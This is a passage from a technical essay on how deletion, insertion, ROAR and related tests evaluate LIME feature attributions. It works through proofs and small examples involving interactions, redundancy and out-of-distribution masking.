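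Copies that show both superpixels, or neither, add nothing to the numerator, because $z_j - z_k = 0$. The remaining copies form pairs that are identical except that one shows $j$ and hides $k$, and the other shows $k$ and hides $j$. Both copies in a pair have the same number of missing superpixels, so LIME is equally likely to draw them and gives them the same kernel weight. The gap between the LIME weights of $j$ and $k$ is therefore a weighted average, over all states of the rest of the picture, of how much higher the model's score is with only $j$ visible than with only $k$ visible of the two.

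If the model is an increasing function of an additive score and $\gamma_j$ is larger than $\gamma_k$, the picture that shows $j$ gets the higher score in every pair. The average difference is therefore positive, and LIME ranks $j$ above $k$. This holds at every kernel width, because the width changes only how much each pair counts. In the three-superpixel example, LIME's weights at the default width are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.14, in the correct order (derived here).

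The argument also works for text. LIME chooses the number of deleted words differently there, but two copies with the same number of missing words are still equally likely and get the same kernel weight (derived here). The proof doesn't use the exact form of the model. LIME's order minimises the deletion area for every model in which, for any two features, one always gives a score at least as high as the other, whatever else is present (derived here).

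The proof does need some conditions on how LIME and the test are run:

- **Enough copies.** The formula describes the weights that LIME approaches as the number of masked copies grows without limit. In Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee, halving the tolerated error in the weights quadruples the number of copies required, so two superpixels with similar weights can easily come out in the wrong order. In an additive model such mistakes are cheap, because swapping neighbours with similar effects barely changes the area.
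- **No regularisation.** Ridge regression is mostly harmless. With unlimited copies and a penalty that grows in proportion to their number, it adds a positive constant to the denominator, which shrinks the gaps between the weights without changing their order (derived here). Limiting the number of nonzero weights is worse, because of the ties it creates.
- **The same replacement.** The tester has to replace the features with the same values as LIME. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that even for a linear model the best ranking changes if the tester adds random noise to the pixels.

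Hama and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual one, also finds the best order when $h$ is smooth with a positive slope. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients would therefore get identical deletion areas on such a model if all three used the same features and replacement values and ran without sampling error. This means the area can't be used to choose between them in the setting where the usual reading has been proved. If they get different scores on a real network, either they were run under different conditions or the network lies outside the class that the proof covers.

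### What an optimal order leaves open

Weights can be the wrong size even when their ranking gives the smallest possible area. For the three-superpixel image, the LIME weights relate to the model's behaviour as follows (derived here).

| Superpixel | Contribution to log-odds | Drop in probability when it alone is removed | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Second | 2 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
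| Third | 1 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All three columns rank the superpixels in the same order, but a user who reads the third LIME weight as the effect of hiding that superpixel would overestimate the effect by a factor of two. The first superpixel contributes three times as much to the log-odds as the third, and hiding it lowers the probability more than six times as much.

LIME's order can also be optimal when its surrogate fits badly. In the guitar example, if the log-odds start at −15 and the neck adds 11 and the body 10, the model gives a probability of almost 1 when both parts are visible and less than 0.02 otherwise. This probability is an increasing function of an additive score, so LIME's order, with the neck just ahead of the body, is provably the best. With a wide kernel, though, the surrogate predicts 0.75 for the full picture, where the model's output is 0.998, and the surrogate's $R^2$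 is only 0.68 (derived here). The surrogate would fit perfectly if the model were linear in the pixels, but that would be because of the linearity, not because the area is small.

The proof assumes a known kind of model and concludes that LIME's order has the smallest area. It does not establish the converse, that a small area means a faithful explanation, which is what someone interpreting a deletion score needs. That person also usually doesn't know what kind of model it is or how small the area could have been. Trying every removal order to find the smallest area is infeasible, since an image with 60 superpixels has about 8 × 10⁸¹ possible orders (derived here).

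Møller and colleagues show that a method can achieve good insertion and deletion areas without estimating the features' effects. They trained a neural network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings that do well on both areas, and tested it on four image classifiers. Its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE. They caution that Ra-NEM's values give only the order of the features, not how much deleting each one would lower the classifier's output.

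## How does the removal order affect the area when features interact?

When features interact, how much the score drops when a feature is removed depends on which features were removed before it. A deletion test measures each feature's effect only once, after all higher-ranked features have been removed. LIME averages the effect over many random masks. With a wide kernel, it estimates the average over all combinations of the other features, weighted equally. For an image with 60 superpixels, there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ such combinations (derived here).

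Hama and colleagues make the same comparison for Shapley values and don't think it counts against either measure. The area and the Shapley value have different definitions, and each is a reasonable proxy for the other. The same goes for LIME. A poor deletion area may mean that LIME got a feature's average effect wrong, or that the average was right but the feature's effect was unusual at the point on the curve where it was removed.

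### Same weights, different areas

Suppose an image has four superpixels and only the first two matter. An AND model, like the guitar model, outputs 1 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. An OR model outputs 1 if at least one is visible. As in the guitar example, both models get the same wide-kernel weights, here 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and LIME's ranking is the best possible for both. But their deletion scores are very different (derived here).

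| Removal order | AND scores | AND area | OR scores | OR area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relevant superpixels first | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |
| One relevant superpixel first, the other last | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 |

Under AND, the model's score drops to zero when the first relevant superpixel is removed, and later removals do not affect the area. The order in the second row makes the serious mistake of ranking a relevant superpixel below two irrelevant ones, but it still gets the best possible area, as do half of the 24 possible orders. Under OR, the score stays at 1 until both relevant superpixels are removed. The same mistake now raises the area from 0.375 to 0.875, the worst possible value, and only 4 of the 24 orders achieve the best area.

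If the model behaves like AND, a low area is weak evidence that a ranking is good, because many bad rankings also get a low area. Random orders average 0.29 under AND and 0.71 under OR, compared with 0.50 for an additive model with the same first and last scores (derived here). On average, a random ranking of the AND model's superpixels gets a lower area than a perfect ranking of the OR model's, so comparing areas across models can be badly misleading.

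### When an interaction enters the curve

Hama and colleagues give a formula that explains these results. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the score when the tester replaces feature $j$ alone. For a pair, $\Delta_{\{j,k\}}$ is the change from replacing both, minus the two separate changes, so it is zero if the features don't interact. Larger sets have similar terms, each of which captures whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained. The sum of the scores along the curve is then

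$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{u} \bigl(n - \lceil u \rceil + 1\bigr)\,\Delta_u,$$

where $u$ runs over all sets of features and $\lceil u \rceil$ is the position of the last member of $u$ in the removal order. For the empty set, $\Delta_u$ is the original score and the position is zero. An interaction has no effect on the curve until the last of its members has gone, and from then on it counts in full. Converted to the deletion area (derived here), the formula is

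$$A = f(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u \neq \varnothing}\bigl(n - \lceil u \rceil + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)\,\Delta_u.$$

Under AND, removing either relevant superpixel alone changes the score by −1. Removing both lowers the score by 1 rather than 2, so the interaction is +1. This cancels the second removal's separate change of −1, so the score stays the same at that step. Under OR, the separate changes are zero and the interaction is −1, so the whole drop occurs at the second removal.

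Because of this delay, a ranking by average effect can miss the best order. Hama and colleagues show this with three features and an insertion test, in which a higher total is better. Added alone to an input that scores 0, the features raise the score by 3, 2 and 1. The first two also have an interaction $A$ (here a number, not an area). If $A = -1.5$, adding both raises the score by 3.5 instead of 5. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two features, which gives 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Adding the features in that order gives scores of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, for a total of 11. Adding the third feature before the second gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, for a total of 11.5. The Shapley order has the lower total of the two whenever $A$ is between −2 and −1.

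With a wide kernel, LIME's weights in this example are also 2.25, 1.25 and 1 (derived here). Each feature of the pair is present in half of the masks that contain the other, so its weight includes half of the interaction.

The same effect occurs with deletion. Suppose an image scores 0.90, and removing its first, second or third superpixel alone lowers the score by 0.60, 0.40 or 0.20. The first two carry some of the same evidence, so removing both lowers the score by only 0.70. LIME's wide-kernel weights are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.20. Removing the superpixels from highest weight to lowest gives scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 and 0, and an area of 0.317. Removing the third before the second gives 0.90, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, and an area of 0.283 (derived here). LIME's averages are correct, but once the first superpixel is gone, removing the second lowers the score by only 0.10, while removing the third still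 lowers it by 0.20.

When three or more features interact, LIME and Shapley values can differ. Shapley values give each of $m$ interacting features a share of $1/m$. The shape-detector result from Garreau and Mardaoui implies that LIME gives each of them only $1/2^{m-1}$. They also show that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of the individual models, which makes mixed cases easy to work out.

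Suppose a model adds 0.70 to the score if three particular superpixels are all visible, and 0.21 if a fourth is visible. LIME's wide-kernel weights are 0.175 for each of the three and 0.21 for the fourth, so the fourth is removed first. But hiding any one of the three in the full picture lowers the score by 0.70, while hiding the fourth lowers it by only 0.21. Removing the superpixels in LIME's order gives an area under the curve of 0.289. Removing one of the three first and the fourth second would give 0.166 (derived here).

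Interactions can also make the best order depend on where the tester stops, which never happens in an additive model. Suppose a model's score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if at least one of two superpixels $a$ and $b$ is visible, plus 0.2 if a third superpixel $c$ is visible. LIME gives $a$ and $b$ weights of 0.3 each and $c$ a weight of 0.2. Over the whole curve, LIME's order has an area of 0.567, and removing $c$ first gives at best 0.633. If the tester stops after one removal, the area is 0.90 for LIME's order and 0.80 for removing $c$ first (derived here). Removing $c$ lowers the score more than any other single removal, but removing $a$ and $b$ lowers it more than any other pair, so no single order gives the largest drop after both one and two removals.

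### How a LIME explanation becomes a removal order

LIME returns feature weights, which the tester has to convert into a removal order. Papers often don't describe this step, although it can change the area considerably.

The proof for additive models requires sorting features by signed weight, which is easily confused with sorting by absolute size. Sarpong and Commey describe deleting features in decreasing order of attribution, but the caption of their accompanying figure gives the order as "decreasing order of attribution magnitude". Suppose an additive model gives an image a score of 0.80, with contributions of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 from three superpixels. For the same explanation, sorting by signed weight gives an area of 0.33, and sorting by absolute size gives 0.50 (derived here).

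*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) found that signs matter in practice too. It used Shapley values to attribute a forecasting model's error to individual input cells, where a cell is one variable at one time step. Cells were then deleted in order of importance, and each ranking was scored by how early the model's performance fell. The signed ranking beat PAX-TS, a method based on local perturbations, in 24 of 27 runs across three datasets, while ranking by absolute value beat it in only 14. The signed ranking deleted the helpful cells first, and the harmful cells left in place made the forecasts worse in the middle of the curve. The numbers don't transfer to LIME because these values describe the model's error rather than its prediction, but the choice between signed and absolute ranking also matters for a LIME explanation with many negative weights.

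When the tester deletes pixels in batches, the tied pixels of one LIME superpixel may be deleted in different batches. The score stays high if the model can still recognise an ear from the part that is left, but falls at once if any damage to the ear prevents recognition. The area then depends on interactions among pixels inside a superpixel, which LIME cannot measure because it always removes the superpixel whole.

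One solution is to delete whole segments. Gevaert and colleagues include a test that does this, Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), which ranks segments by their average attribution. Their version uses about 100 segments from an algorithm called SLIC, which needn't match the superpixels that LIME used. For a test of LIME alone, it seems better to reuse LIME's superpixels. The choice of unit affects results. Gevaert and colleagues found that pixel deletion and IROF agreed less closely on large photographs than on small images.

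Limiting an explanation to $K$ features leaves all the others tied in the removal order. If the model is additive and LIME has kept the right features, the ties have little effect on the area, because the remaining features have smaller effects. Ties can matter much more when features interact. In the four-superpixel example, suppose $K = 1$ and LIME keeps one of the two relevant superpixels. Under AND, the area is 0.125 however the program breaks the tie. Under OR, it is 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875, depending on where the program's arbitrary tie-breaking rule places the other relevant superpixel (derived here).

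LIME's ranking also depends on its random masks. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows an image for which two random seeds gave clearly different explanations, even with 16,384 masked copies. The Jaccard index, the number of features the two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either, was below 0.4. If each explanation lists five superpixels, they share at most two (derived here). The surrogate's $R^2$ for the image was also close to zero.

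Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to tiny kernel weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. Their kernel uses the number of missing superpixels as its squared distance, so a copy missing 10 of 20 superpixels gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The same copy gets a weight of 0.50 with the cosine distance, which Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default. Tiny weights therefore can't explain instability under the cosine version.

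Interactions can make LIME's ranking vary between runs under either kernel. If all copies have equal weight, the standard error of a LIME weight is about $2s/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of copies and $s$ is the typical gap between the surrogate and the model (derived here). For a model that is linear in the superpixels, the gap is zero and every seed gives the same ranking. For the AND and OR models, $s$ is 0.25, so 1,000 copies give a standard error of 0.016. This error is too small to change the order when the weights are 0.5 and 0, but in an image with dozens of superpixels whose weights differ by less than 0.01, the order will change from run to run. The deletion area from a single run of LIME is therefore only one of a range of possible scores, and researchers should report the spread over several seeds.

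### Removing the least relevant features first

The tester can also remove the least relevant features first (LeRF), in which case a larger area is better. The two removal orders detect different mistakes in the ranking (derived here).

| Model | Ranking | MoRF area (lower is better) | LeRF area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both relevant superpixels at the top | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| AND | One at the top, one at the bottom | 0.125 | 0.125 |
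| OR | Both relevant superpixels at the top | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| OR | One at the top, one at the bottom | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Only the LeRF test detects the misplaced superpixel under AND, and only the MoRF test detects it under OR. The gap between the two areas detects it in both models, falling from 0.5 for the correct ranking to zero for the wrong one. Hama and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the two curves is zero for random rankings, whatever interactions the model has, whereas the expected MoRF area varies with the model.

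*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) reported that the model's score fell faster when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first than when pixels were removed in random order or lowest-scoring first. This supports a single explanation method, but it doesn't show whether the two directions would rank several methods alike. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) cites an experiment by Srinivas and colleagues that casts doubt on the MoRF direction. In that experiment, random scores did about as well as real attribution methods when pixels were removed in descending order. The paper therefore removes the least important pixels first, to check whether low-scoring pixels are really unimportant. A model that behaves like AND would let random scores do this well, but damage to the image from the removal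 itself could too.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the clearest evidence that the two removal orders can disagree. It compared eight gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers removed pixels in both orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), and ranked the methods by the classifier's accuracy. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed average colour, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.01, so a method's rank in one was almost no help in predicting its rank in the other. When they also retrained the classifier on the altered images, the correlation was −0.01. In that setting, one variant of integrated gradients was the worst of four in the MoRF test and the best of the four in the LeRF test.

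Interactions are probably not the main reason for this disagreement. When the researchers filled each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, the correlation rose to 0.58 without retraining and 0.61 with it. They attribute much of the original disagreement to masks that leak class information, where the shape of the removed area reveals the class. But substantial disagreement remained, and they point out that full agreement may not even be desirable, since a method might be especially good at identifying irrelevant pixels. The AND and OR models support this point, because the two directions disagree there without any leakage.

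Gevaert and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the MoRF and LeRF tests are largely redundant and that researchers can save time by running only one. They tested 14 methods, including LIME, and found strong negative correlations between the two scores. A negative correlation means agreement here, because a good explanation has a low MoRF score and a high LeRF score. However, they computed these correlations across images within each method and then averaged over the methods. Their result means that an image with a low MoRF score tends to have a high LeRF score under the same method. The two tests can still disagree about which method is best, which is usually what a researcher comparing LIME with another method wants to know.

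In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) warned that rankings of methods based on such scores "can be untrustworthy". According to Gevaert and colleagues, removal order was one of the details that greatly influenced the scores in that study. A comparison that reports only MoRF areas should therefore be treated as provisional until someone has also run the LeRF test.

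### Redundant features

The OR model is a simple case of redundancy because either of two features is enough. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, warn that LIME and similar tools may spread importance across near-duplicate features and that this can make rankings unstable. They suggest reading a deletion curve in two parts. The early part reflects the highest-ranked features, while the later part may also reflect interactions, remaining redundancy and increasingly unfamiliar inputs.

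This is sensible advice, but redundancy can distort the early part of the curve too. Under OR, removing LIME's top superpixel leaves the score at 1 because the other relevant superpixel is still there. Someone who looked only at the start of the curve would conclude that LIME had chosen badly, even though its ranking is the best possible.

It also matters whether the redundancy is in the data or in the model. In an example from Sengupta and colleagues, the output depends on one feature, $X_1$, and a second feature, $X_2$, copies $X_1$ with varying accuracy. Their method measures the information that each feature adds beyond its close relatives. As the copy becomes exact, that amount falls to zero for both features if the method compares each with the other. But a deletion test of a model that uses only $X_1$ would show a drop for $X_1$ and none for $X_2$ (derived here). Correlated inputs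 produce an interaction on the deletion curve only if the model treats them as substitutes. If the model adds up the contributions of two duplicate words, the words don't interact, and the deletion test works as it does for any additive model.

When a model uses features as substitutes, methods that remove one feature at a time do badly. Zhao and colleagues trained a forecaster on two noisy copies of the same signal, plus six irrelevant inputs. At a correlation of 0.98 between the copies, removing each input cell on its own credited the pair with about 50 per cent of the value lost when both copies were removed together, while Shapley values credited it with about 104 per cent. At a correlation of 0.20, they could not distinguish the two approaches. In their 27 deletion runs on real data, the signed Shapley ranking beat the one-at-a-time ranking 26 times. The advantage did not persist when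 they filled the removed cells with values predicted from the remaining ones, and they acknowledge that Shapley rankings are not optimal for deletion in general.

LIME handles a redundant pair about as well as Shapley values do, since its two weights of 0.5 under OR add up to the full effect. It does worse with larger groups. If any one of five superpixels is enough for the prediction, as might happen with a zebra's stripes, each gets a wide-kernel weight of 1/16, and the five weights add up to 0.31 of their joint effect (derived here). A patch of background that independently adds 0.1 to the score would rank above all five.

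*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes that a reliable explanation method should not arbitrarily favour one redundant feature over another. With unlimited copies, LIME meets this standard for the OR model because it gives both relevant superpixels the same weight. But a deletion test has to remove one of them first. Sengupta and colleagues deal with a similar problem when they compare rankings. They group features whose correlation is at least 0.85 and count two rankings as agreeing if they select the same groups. A tester could likewise remove a group of substitutes in a single step when producing a deletion curve. Under OR, the score would then fall to zero at the first removal.

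## Does the prediction fall because evidence is missing or because the input is unfamiliar?

Halfway along a deletion curve, half of a photograph is black, or half the words in a review are gone. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and training does not guarantee a sensible output for them. The score may fall because evidence for the class is missing, because the input is unfamiliar, or for both reasons, and the curve looks the same in each case.

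Unfamiliar input can have a large effect on the area. Suppose the classifier for the five-word review has never processed a text with gaps, and each missing word halves its score in addition to removing that word's own contribution (derived here).

| Removal order | Area if gaps do no harm | Area if each gap halves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Random, average over all orders | 0.50 | 0.21 |
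| Least relevant first | 0.66 | 0.24 |

With the gap-sensitive classifier, the worst possible ranking gets an area of 0.24, which is lower than the best ranking gets with the tolerant classifier. The order of the three rows doesn't change, because a penalty that depends only on the number of missing words scales every ranking's score equally at each step. A random-order control would therefore expose the problem. The control helps less if the penalty depends on the shape of the gaps, as it often does for images.

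### When random pixels beat the explanation

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, compared six attribution methods with random removal on photographs from ImageNet, a large recognition benchmark. For each method, they removed pixels in order of importance and tracked the score of the true class. At the start of the curve, random removal lowered the score quite fast compared with the explanations, even though an explanation ought to beat random removal easily. This advantage faded only as more pixels were removed. The pattern was the same whether they replaced pixels with zeros or noise.

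The three methods with the best results resemble random removal because they pick out isolated pixels, leaving holes scattered across the altered image. The other three, including Grad-CAM, remove connected regions.

To separate the two influences, Wang and Wang removed pixels at random from the $N$ that Grad-CAM ranked most important. This scattered the holes but kept them roughly within the region that Grad-CAM marked as important. The score fell faster than when pixels were removed in Grad-CAM's order or entirely at random, and the difference was greatest when about half of the $N$ pixels were gone. The scattered pixels had lower Grad-CAM values on average than the same number taken from the top of the ranking, yet removing them lowered the score more. Both the content of the pixels and the pattern of the holes must have contributed to the fall.

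LIME was not among the six methods, but it removes solid patches, averaging about 840 pixels each in a 224 × 224 photograph with 60 superpixels (derived here). If a tester compares LIME with a gradient-based method by deleting pixels, the gradient-based method is likely to benefit from leaving scattered holes, regardless of which explanation is more accurate. A random-order control for LIME should shuffle the deletion order of whole superpixels, since deleting individual pixels in random order would damage the image differently.

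### LIME and the test can share an error

Like deletion curves, LIME relies on the model's outputs for masked inputs, so its weights can include the effect of the masking itself. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "dog". Painting over the dog's head lowers the score by 0.40, and painting over its body lowers it by 0.20. Painting over a stretch of brick wall lowers it by 0.30, but only because the large flat patch itself reduces the score. With a different wall behind the dog, the score would still have been 0.90.

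If these effects are additive, LIME's weights are 0.40 for the head, 0.30 for the wall and 0.20 for the body. Removing the superpixels in this order gives a deletion area of 0.383. An explanation that put the wall last would better describe how the model treats real photographs, but its area would be 0.417 (derived here), so it would score worse on the deletion test than the misleading explanation.

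The proof that LIME finds the best deletion order for an additive model assumes that LIME and the deletion test use the same replacement values. When they do, any reaction the model has to those values affects both LIME's weights and the deletion curve, so the two agree. A low area under the curve is then good evidence that LIME has described the model's behaviour on masked inputs, but much weaker evidence about its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

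Someone could deliberately exploit the differences between perturbed samples and real data. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Slack and colleagues that these differences can cause LIME to give innocuous explanations of biased classifiers. A deletion test that masks inputs in the same way would probably trigger the same innocuous behaviour and seem to confirm the false explanation.

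### Networks with a known mechanism

Nobody knows which pixels matter to an ordinary network, so it is hard to tell how far unfamiliar inputs distort the test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand. Their network takes an image with patches of several known colours, counts the pixels of each colour and outputs the most common colour. They therefore know which pixels count for or against each answer.

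In one version, the network ignores any colour it was not designed for. In the other, unknown colours activate extra channels with random connections to the counting stage, imitating a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues ranked several attribution methods by how well they matched the true mechanism, then ranked them again by deletion and by insertion. The rank correlation between the deletion ranking and the true-mechanism ranking was 0.61 when the network ignored unknown colours and 0.47 when it reacted to them. For insertion, the corresponding correlations were 0.42 and 0.02.

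Unfamiliar inputs clearly made both tests worse, and insertion nearly useless. Deletion was far from perfect even without them. One likely reason is that the F1 score used as the measure of truth depended on the sizes of the attributions, while deletion uses only their order. The drop may not be the same size in trained networks, because the designers chose how strongly unknown colours would disturb the count.

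LIME's F1 score in this setting depended on how the image was divided into superpixels. It was below 0.5 with one older segmentation algorithm, below 0.6 with quickshift (LIME's default), and above 0.6 with SAM (a neural network for segmentation). Some of LIME's errors therefore come from the superpixels, and familiar replacement values would not remove those errors.

### Is the response to a masked input an error?

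The ordinary deletion test has a good defence, which some of its critics accept. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that for a single trained model, the score unambiguously fell because the tester replaced some features. The score might have stayed up if the training data had included masked inputs, but that would have produced a different model.

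I think this is correct but incomplete. A model's response to masked inputs is real, repeatable behaviour, and a user may want to know about it, for example if a camera's lens is often partly covered. Samek and colleagues filled squares of each image with random values, and the resulting curve correctly measures how the network responds to such pictures, however unnatural they look.

Hase and colleagues object to how people interpret the result. People told that a word was important expect this to reflect what the model learned about that word from its training data. But the model learned nothing from that data about inputs it never saw, so its response to them depends heavily on things like the random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey something other than what people expect.

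Their example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. The tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token that never occurred in the training data. Suppose two training runs produce models that agree on every real word and both give "excellent" a score of 0.90. The first happens to give the mask token 0.50, and the second gives it 0.80. The word's measured importance is then 0.40 in the first model and 0.10 in the second, and the deletion areas are 0.70 and 0.85 (derived here), though nothing about the word or the training data explains these differences.

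So the defence supports a claim about how the model responds when these patches are painted over, but not the claim most people take from a LIME explanation, which is about what the model relies on in ordinary photographs. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which makes altered images familiar by training new networks on them. ROAR computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the pixels, highest-ranked first, with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. The more the new network's accuracy falls, the better the explanation is supposed to be. The paper reports results from five networks trained for each setting, to average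 out chance differences.

Their random-removal control is the clearest sign of how much unfamiliarity can matter. The network correctly classified 76.68 per cent of untouched ImageNet photographs, but only 0.5 per cent when 90 per cent of the pixels were removed at random. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels held enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it. Retraining recovered about 83 per cent of the lost accuracy (derived here).

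However, the retrained network is not the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, and that if it doesn't, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images whose classes depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a faithful explanation would highlight those. If a tester removed them and retrained, the new network might use the central objects instead, and its accuracy would barely fall. ROAR would then give the faithful explanation a poor score (derived here).

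The toy example Hooker and colleagues use to validate ROAR has a similar problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they started removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a terrible ranking a good score.

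But all 16 features shared a common source of noise. A least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four, so it gives those 12 nonzero coefficients (derived here), and removing them spoils its predictions. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the label, but faithfulness concerns what the trained model uses, which the test without retraining correctly identified.

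ROAR is also poorly suited to LIME for practical reasons. It evaluates explanations across a whole dataset, as Hase and colleagues note, whereas LIME explains one prediction. At 1,000 masked copies per image, explaining ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would take 1.2 billion model queries before the first retraining (derived here). Hooker and colleagues did not include LIME. They found that basic gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings. Only two methods, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did clearly better than random.

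### Holes that reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes a simple case in which the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the position of the hole to get the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

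The researchers tested how much real masks reveal about an image's class by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy when the masks came from one variant of integrated gradients, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. ROAR accuracies for such a method could therefore largely reflect the shapes of the removed regions.

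They made the removed pixels harder to detect by filling them with the same noisy blend of neighbouring pixels that brought the two removal orders closer together. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all of them together. A small network that they trained to detect replaced pixels made almost no errors when the filling was a fixed colour and far more when it was the blend.

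The blended filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining was 0.15 for a fixed colour and 0.84 for the blended filling. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, it rose from 0.09 to 0.94. The researchers therefore dropped the retraining step and called the test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds for one explanation method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR, and it evaluates the original model instead of a retrained one.

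*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD alongside insertion and deletion, because the pattern of removed pixels can leak information in those tests.

It is less clear whether ROAD suits LIME. Blending works well for scattered pixels because their neighbours are intact. Inside a missing superpixel of 840 pixels, most neighbours are missing too, so the fill becomes a smooth blend of the colours at the superpixel's edge (derived here). This fill may be nearly as unfamiliar to the network as a grey patch, and it doesn't match the mean colour that LIME uses.

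### A reward for blurry maps

The pattern of removed pixels matters even without any leak. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo removed pixels from photographs of birds without using any model to choose them. They removed either pixels at random or a single random rectangle of the same area, then retrained the network, as ROAR requires.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
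|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Removing a rectangle gets a much better ROAR score than removing scattered pixels, although neither choice contains any information about a model. A retrained network can still recognize a bird from the scattered pixels that remain, but not from the corner of a branch left outside the rectangle.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it cannot add information about the model, as they prove with a standard theorem of information theory. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A different smoothing filter gave almost the same result.

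They also constructed a case in which processing a map destroys all its information about the model, yet the score improves. The label equals the first of two pixels, and the original map points to one pixel or the other, depending on the model. The processed map points to the first pixel for every model. Removing that pixel always destroys the information about the label, so ROAR gives the processed map a better score.

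This bias is the opposite of the one Wang and Wang found. Scattered holes do more damage than solid ones to a network that has never seen them, but less after retraining. LIME's maps consist of solid patches, so a comparison with a gradient-based method probably handicaps LIME in ordinary pixel deletion and favours it in ROAR (derived here). If LIME loses one test and wins the other, the reason may be unrelated to either explanation's accuracy. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how blurry the maps are alongside the scores, which would at least let readers check for this bias.

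### Weighting by familiarity

Another approach leaves the model and the filling alone and corrects the score. Qiu and colleagues multiply each point on the deletion curve by an "inlier score" $s$, which estimates how likely it is that an image belongs to the original data. The area becomes

$$\text{Deletion}^{+} = \int_0^1 p(\theta)\, s(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the class probability after a fraction $\theta$ of the pixels has gone. A separately trained network supplies $s$ by comparing the image's features with typical features of each class. The original image gets a score of 1, a completely grey one gets 0, and other images are scaled between them.

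The correction can change which of two methods scores better. Qiu and colleagues compared RISE with RISE+, a version of RISE that uses the same inlier scores to build its explanations. The results below are for one network on a smaller photo collection.

| Explanation | Deletion area | Deletion+ area |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.187 | 0.120 |
| RISE+ | 0.212 | 0.083 |

RISE scores better than RISE+ on the ordinary area under the deletion curve, but worse on the corrected area, Deletion+. The Deletion+ result is weak support for RISE+, because RISE+ builds its explanations with the same quantity that Deletion+ uses to score them.

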